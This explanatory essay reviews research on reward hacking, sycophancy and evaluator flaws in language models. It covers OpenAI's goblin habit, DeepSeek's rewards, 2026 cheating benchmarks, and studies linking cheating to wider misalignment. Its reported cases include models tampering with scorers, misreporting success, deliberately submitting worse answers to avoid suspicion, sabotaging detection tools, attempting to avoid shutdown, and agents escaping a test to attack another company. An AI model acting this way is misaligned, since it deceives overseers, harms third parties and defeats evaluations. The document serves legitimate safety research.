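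Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give direct feedback, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. Most of these measures improve detection, and only the new weighting changes what the model learns from. Long-term satisfaction is itself a proxy that OpenAI could measure badly.

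### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

The GPT-5 series developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which was much less serious but took far longer to explain. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time.

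Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again, looking first at where the words appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", called for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer without that personality. An internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

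The prompt explained part of the difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not describe how this reward worked, but it was probably a learned evaluator, because no simple program can recognise playful nerdiness.

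The 76.2% figure gives the direction of the preference but not its size. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but answers that mention goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. This makes little difference to the policy, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. In the CHERRL experiments, policies likewise tended to exploit a rewarded feature sooner when it appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones.

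OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that during training, use of the words rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without that prompt. In theory, other answers should not have changed, because the exact solution of the standard objective treats each prompt separately. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. If the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had tripled from 2% to 6%, for example, the share of other answers mentioning them would also have roughly tripled, perhaps from 0.02% to 0.06%, which few readers would notice.

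The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often collect a model's answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Once the policy had started to write about goblins, some of these examples contained them, and training on them made a model more likely to write about goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many such examples, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

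OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI gave Codex an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

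The incident gives some support to the cautious side's premise that correcting an evaluator does not remove what a policy has already learned. The habit even carried over into a later model. But it was a habit of vocabulary, and the account gives no evidence that the model had learned to exploit its graders in general. It was also unusually easy to investigate, because a program can count mentions of goblins. If the reward had favoured unfounded confidence, OpenAI would have had no word to search for and might have mistaken the gradual rise for an improvement in style.

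### DeepSeek's rewards, from R1 to V4

A developer can avoid such errors by not training on learned evaluators. DeepSeek did this for the reasoning stages of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later published in *Nature*) explains that a reward model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that the policy may find shortcuts. This matches the overoptimisation curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

DeepSeek used programs instead of learned evaluators to compare mathematical answers with a key, run code, and check that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on these rewards alone. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, faults that a check of the final answer does not penalise.

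For the full R1, DeepSeek therefore combined several methods, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, sets out in four stages:

1. The base model learned from selected examples of long reasoning.
2. It went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rewards from programs only.
3. DeepSeek sampled answers from the result, kept the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
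4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and added scores from reward models.

DeepSeek used learned evaluators only at the end of training, and only for requests that its programs could not grade. The survey argues that this was feasible because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Adding the preference rewards late also gave the policy less opportunity to exploit them.

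Models trained with rewards from programs have cheated too. In 2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, guessing the answer from file information or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut. R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%, even though it had never trained on a learned evaluator. The models differ in far more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show that program-based rewards cause cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, also notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they train models on complex software tasks, where programs do much of the grading.

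In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek hoped that someone would build a robust reward model. For V4, it instead moved to rubrics and had the policy judge its own outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes a new training process in which DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each area, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction-following, with rewards designed for that area. A single model then learns to match the experts' output probabilities on text that it writes itself.

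This keeps a flawed reward for one area from directly affecting the training of the other experts. But the final model imitates the experts, so it may pick up habits that their evaluators rewarded by mistake, much as GPT-5.5 picked up the habit of mentioning goblins from earlier outputs. The change from R1 to V4 suggests that DeepSeek now considers judges with rubrics useful enough for training a leading model, but not that the judges are hard to exploit.

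Academic work shows how developers can combine a judge with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for sources and write research reports. An LLM judge grades each report against a rubric, for a score between 0 and 1. The full reward is

reward = 0.5 · rubric + 0.2 · format + 0.2 · citations + 0.1 · search

The rubric has the largest weight because it measures the content, but a policy can still offset a 0.2 loss in the rubric score with a 0.5 gain in the citation score. If citations are easier to improve than content, training may favour that exchange, so developers who mix rewards need to track each part as well as the total. Developers could not have detected the problem with GPT-4o from a rising total reward.

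### The cheating rates of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Citing its reward-hacking benchmark, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

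| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the estimate for its predecessor, Opus 5, is well outside that range, which is good evidence that this model family improved on the same test.

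The benchmark uses practical tasks and defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The benchmark does not measure whether a model has learned to score well with a reward model or an LLM judge through its writing style, so flattery, padded answers and repeated mentions of goblins would not raise its cheating rate. Gray Swan tests sycophancy in a separate benchmark.

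The low rates may also be partly due to the models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This fits with Anthropic's audit of the related model Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

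On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But in some cases where the benchmark's grader seemed to have made an error, Fable 5.2 had in fact cheated, describing its solution with different numbers from those in its code. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from a public coding benchmark. The tentative conclusion is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does and has improved mainly on the more obvious kinds of cheating. The work took only a couple of days and the key comparison used one environment, so the results give some reason to doubt Gray Swan's figures but don't refute them.

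Earlier results from 2026 were worse, though they came from different tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a report by the evaluation group METR covering February and March. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a coding test, sometimes making elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Because the tasks differ, comparing 80% with 4.1% would greatly overstate how precisely anyone can measure the improvement.

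*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), written for the research organisation Transluce, avoids the problem of artificial tests by examining 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it had failed to convert. A judge that reads only the summary could give such a false report a good score, but the session records do not show whether a reward of this kind caused the behaviour.

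### How cases become public

OpenAI published both of its accounts after users had noticed the behaviour, so the accounts are poor evidence of how often evaluators cause errors that users do not notice. A company also risks less by explaining why its model often mentioned goblins than by explaining, for example, a reward that taught the model to invent medical evidence.

Companies sometimes publish harmful cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth, so the company later widened the search to about 481 million. Even a developer with full access to its records can overlook a serious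 case. The incidents happened in tests that had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, and they provide no evidence about learned evaluators.

Outside parties can also force a company to disclose a problem. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages in which they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. When a model's answers are subtly biased in tone or content, there is no comparable victim to report the problem.

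Users' complaints fill some of the gap. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 328 as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful. They also describe only behaviour; OpenAI needed the scores that one reward had given during training to trace the goblins to their source, and outsiders rarely have access to such records.

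## Experiments on how evaluator errors lead to wider misalignment

OpenAI's goblins spread to answers that the faulty reward never scored, but they did little harm. A more serious concern is that a model trained on flawed scores could become deceptive or resist oversight in situations unrelated to the original flaw. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A flawed score rewards some bad conduct, such as flattery or invented evidence.
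2. The model learns either that conduct alone or a general aim of pleasing its grader.
3. What it has learned carries over to new settings, where it may take more harmful forms.
4. Tests scored by similar graders fail to reveal the change.

There is good evidence for the first step, since policies trained against learned evaluators have flattered users, invented facts and misled human raters. But a model could do all of this and never do anything worse, so the other steps need separate evidence. Most of that evidence comes from models trained on hackable code tests, which are programs meant to check solutions that can be made to accept wrong ones. Researchers dispute how far these results apply to learned evaluators.

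### Learning a habit or learning to please the grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is a way of choosing how to behave. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that skips every difficult test purely from habit is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, while a reward-seeking model with an accurate grader may behave impeccably. In one of their examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

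The difference affects how well correcting the evaluator works. If a policy has only learned to flatter, further training with an evaluator that penalises flattery can remove the habit. A policy that has learned to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly would also stop flattering, but it would then exploit any errors left in the evaluator.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can acquire such a general aim. They trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited biases that they had left out of this second stage of training.

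In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their learned evaluator was a language model that counted how many of the biases an answer exploited. They paired the highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the lowest-scoring ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They removed all examples involving five of the biases, but after training the model exploited those five more often too. Training the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

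One internal feature of the trained model became active when the model exploited quite different biases, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. This suggests a shared mechanism, although the feature also responds to technical writing in general.

Both experiments show that a model can learn to exploit its grader's biases in general, but the researchers built these models to do so and gave them descriptions of the held-out biases. An ordinary policy doesn't have these descriptions, though published audits of reward models could supply some of them.

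### From small cheats to sabotage

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known early test of whether misconduct rewarded in training carries over to new situations. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse conduct, from agreeing with a user's political views to editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a mock copy of the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model not trained on these tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

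Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. This supports the worry that correcting an evaluator comes too late, though the tampering occurred in only about 0.14% of trials. The experiment also used rewards designed to favour misconduct, so it did not test the accidental errors of a learned evaluator.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models without a reward signal, fine-tuning them on about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a stated grading method on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models went on to exploit graders in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misconduct, including attempts to avoid shutdown. Control training on honest answers did not have this effect. Yudelson and Ivanov point out in *Reward Hacking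 Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) that not all of these models developed the wider misconduct.

The strongest result comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a model how to cheat on programming tests, using either synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and where these cheats worked. One cheat exits the program with a success code before any test runs. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects.

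At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about deceiving its developers. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Misalignment rose only after the model had learned to cheat in training, so reading the documents did not cause it by itself.

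Three measures reduced the wider misalignment: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The misalignment therefore seems to depend less on the cheating itself than on whether the model treats it as forbidden.

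A policy that adds lists to its answers because a learned reward model scores them higher breaks no instruction, so it may learn nothing about itself that could affect its behavior on other tasks. Inventing a quotation to get a higher score from a judge model is closer to the cheating that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers couldn't use Anthropic's models or environments, so they rebuilt the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom used hackable code tests to train four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

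Most models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs with synthetic documents and no hints, the two Olmo models that learned to cheat had average misalignment scores of 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this misalignment came from one test, which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. In the run with the highest average score, the model framed the colleague 65% of the time, but its misalignment rates on the other tests were at most 5.5%.

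As a control, the researchers trained the same models in the same way with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its control had become slightly misaligned. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models. The results of their inoculation prompting test were also unclear, and on two measures the most misaligned models were ones trained with such prompts.

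In one comparison, a model trained with a KL penalty showed less misalignment, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at a problem on which it then cheated. The penalty may have reduced the misalignment or only made it harder to see.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider range of hackable programming tasks. They gave the models no documents about cheating and used no KL penalty. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before looking for a trick. On tasks where the researchers expected no single trick to always work, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

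The models also cheated on new tasks, especially programming ones, but rarely did anything worse. Their scores on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, both before and after training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. GPT-OSS soon resumed cheating, but its other behavior did not measurably change.

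Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. In new environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up, whereas a persistent reward-seeker would have kept searching. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad conduct. The missing documents could also explain why the result differs from Anthropic's, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment when they gave only hints in the prompt.

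Fine-tuning on examples of cheating at coding tasks has also produced little wider misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on such examples, and it gave no misaligned answers on the main measure. However, an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active, which the researchers consider a possible early warning of misalignment.

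Published experiments may overstate how often cheating leads to wider misalignment. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's article says that several private attempts to produce such misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and were never published.

### From code tests to learned evaluators

The source of the training signal differs between these studies:

| Study | Training signal | What carried over |
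|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Rewards designed to favour misconduct | Reward tampering, rarely |
| Taylor and colleagues | Examples to imitate, no reward | Hacking, and wider misconduct in some models |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Hackable code tests | Hacking and wider misconduct |
| Golechha and colleagues | Hackable code tests | Wider misconduct, inconsistently |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Hackable code tests | Hacking, but almost no wider misconduct |
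| Sheshadri and colleagues | Learned evaluator designed to reward biases | Exploitation of untrained biases |

None of these experiments trained a policy on an ordinary reward model or LLM judge and then looked for sabotage or deception elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that learned and programmed rewards share a structural weakness because both are imperfect proxies for what people want. On this view, it shouldn't matter much whether a model fools a unit test or a judge. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) offers some support for this, using a wider set of loopholes. In its experiments, models learned to copy text to raise an automatic metric, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, and to change an exposed score. These strategies transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Some were harder to remove when learned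 through reinforcement learning than when learned by imitation.

The comparison may not hold. Ending a program before the tests run plainly doesn't solve the problem, but errors in learned evaluators are often matters of degree, such as scoring confident answers slightly too high. A policy can exploit these errors while still doing most of what the user asked. Training on learned evaluators has also left some bad behaviors unchanged, such as sycophancy in the *Rent-Seeking Language Models* experiments.

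Models may also represent grading by a script differently from evaluation by a human. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an early experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated prompts where it was told a script would check its work from prompts where it was told a human would evaluate it. Pushing the activity towards the script side made the model more Machiavellian and more inclined to violence, and pushing it towards the human side did the opposite. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. A reward model that imitates human preferences could fall on either side.

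### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a more direct measure of the second step. They could not just tell a model what its grader rewards, because capable models may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised it as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

They therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented news articles, manuals and other documents that said OpenAI's grader rewards one code style, such as single quotation marks, while users prefer another, such as double quotation marks. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behavior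 to imitate.

The conflict between the two parties is essential. A model that learned only that its grader liked single quotation marks might assume that users liked them too. In an early trial with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse it. With opposing preferences, the measure is

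grader gap = (rate of a feature when the grader wants it and the other party does not) − (rate when their preferences are swapped)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

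They then measured four versions of o3 saved during a training run to improve its capabilities, without safety training. The average gap favouring the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and a test of promise-keeping, but results were mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

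The promise-keeping test involves more than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. For this test, the researchers used documents about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost, with the leadership wanting the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap |
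|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify reports for a regulator gave a similar result. The difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

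Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on unit tests. The average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats from training, so the models seem to have learned something about graders in general.

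These results support the second step when the reward comes from a program. The documents described an automatic code grader, and the Redwood models had learned from unit tests. Højmark and colleagues define graders to include reward models, but they did not test whether training on a reward model has the same effect. The main trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways.

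Reward-seeking also does not always lead to broader misconduct. OpenAI's study of how models reason about oversight found that such reasoning increased during the same o3 run. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes the study's finding that the model never adopted a misaligned persona and showed no misalignment on two tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Yudelson and Ivanov's results support the same conclusion, since they started from the same two base models as Redwood. A model may learn to pursue what its grader rewards without becoming malicious, but it could still cause serious harm if the grader rewards harmful conduct.

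### Signs of grader awareness

Grader awareness means a model reasons about how a grader will score its work or represents the grader internally. This is weaker evidence than the grader gap because it need not affect behaviour. Højmark and colleagues collect several examples from system cards, in which companies describe tests of their new models.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, early versions of the model speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit that grader. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that accessed the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution,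 because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that some of its reward depended on modelling the grader, though representing the grader could also help it understand what a task requires.

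When a model reasons about how it will be graded, it sometimes considers that the grader may be a learned evaluator. In an example from OpenAI, a model deciding whether to falsify a log thought that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". If it was right, the score would depend on whether the log was convincing, not on whether it was true.

Evaluation awareness is related but different, because a model can recognise a test without considering how anyone will score it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A tool presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which describes a model's internal activity in words, also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but did not say so.

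### When tests share the grader's weaknesses

A reward-seeking model may do well on tests of alignment because those tests have graders too. If 10% of models are reward-seekers, and 95% of reward-seekers and 90% of other models pass a certain test, then 10.5% of the models that pass are reward-seekers, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass about whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues add that training against failures on such tests may only teach a model more about what its graders reward.

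Direct evidence for this fourth step is limited. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when a rubric omitted important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, but judges without a rubric did not. A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because it applied the same incomplete rubric. However, their experiment concerns answer quality, not sabotage or deception.

In a closer example, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically, but the differences and samples were small.

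Training a model against a monitor can make this worse by teaching it to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their model to conceal its aim, and it then almost never confessed under automated questioning. When they examined its internal activity, they still found the feature linked to exploiting biases.

Graders can also report misalignment where there is none. Golechha and colleagues had to replace the original graders in their tests because those graders sometimes counted gibberish or an academic discussion of self-preservation as misconduct.

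So developers can miss misalignment if they test only in familiar settings with familiar graders, but other tests can reveal it. In the earlier experiments, the evidence of wider misconduct came mostly from tests that put models in situations unlike their training. Methods such as the grader gap add information because they change what the model believes about its grader instead of just recording whether the grader approves.

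### Training on beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested at OpenAI whether good conduct can also carry over, as bad conduct can. The researchers used a language model to write realistic conversations, each calling for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or care about serious risks. The conversations covered 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. In one type of medical conversation, for example, a truthful model should correct an unsupported claim.

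Each conversation came with a written rubric for the model's conduct, which gave criteria for a good response and listed failures to avoid. The paper doesn't name the system that applied these rubrics during training, but it was almost certainly a learned evaluator, since an ordinary program could not judge whether a response met such criteria.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. The baseline model used the same amount of computation but only ordinary data. The model trained on the traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other areas. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

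Two further experiments made it less likely that the gains came from overlap between the training and test subjects. A model trained only on the health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score on a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. A model trained without the health and science conversations still improved on health and mental-health tests.

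To isolate the effect of the reward, a third experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did when the reward targeted the traits. The improvement therefore depended more on what the evaluator rewarded than on the conversations.

The tests used many different graders, so the graders are less likely to all share a weakness. Some tests needed no judge. The model improved by 4.7 points on a multiple-choice science test and by 7.1 points on a set of software tasks, so the training had not obviously reduced its capabilities. But many alignment tests require a judgement about text. In HealthBench, for instance, a language model applies rubrics written by physicians, which is similar to the grading used in training.

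Refusals also explain some of the improvement. On the alignment tests, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither had refused, and found an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 tests. Seven of those tests measured traits the model had been trained on. Scores on the other 13 rose by an average of only 0.061, and scores on two tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning hardly changed (+0.002 and −0.003). Refusing may be the right response in such tests, but these two provide no evidence that the model behaved better when it answered. The result on impossible programming tasks is more convincing, because the score rose by 0.218 while refusals fell.

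It is still unclear whether the model acquired the traits or learned what graders of such traits reward. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products, to make it harder for the model to recognise a test. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. The smaller gain on realistic prompts could mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or that ordinary prompts leave less room for improvement.

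The good conduct was also fairly resistant to pressure. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on the traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. When the researchers instead fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the score of a model trained on the traits fell by 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. That comparison does not separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

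This work is evidence against the idea that training on learned evaluators inevitably makes models less trustworthy. It also supports the third step of the argument, because it shows that rewarded behavior can spread far beyond the training tasks. An evaluator that mostly rewards honest work might do more good than its errors do harm, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test this by planting errors in theirs. They also did not measure the grader gap. Measuring it could help show whether the model would remain honest if it came to believe that its grader preferred something else.
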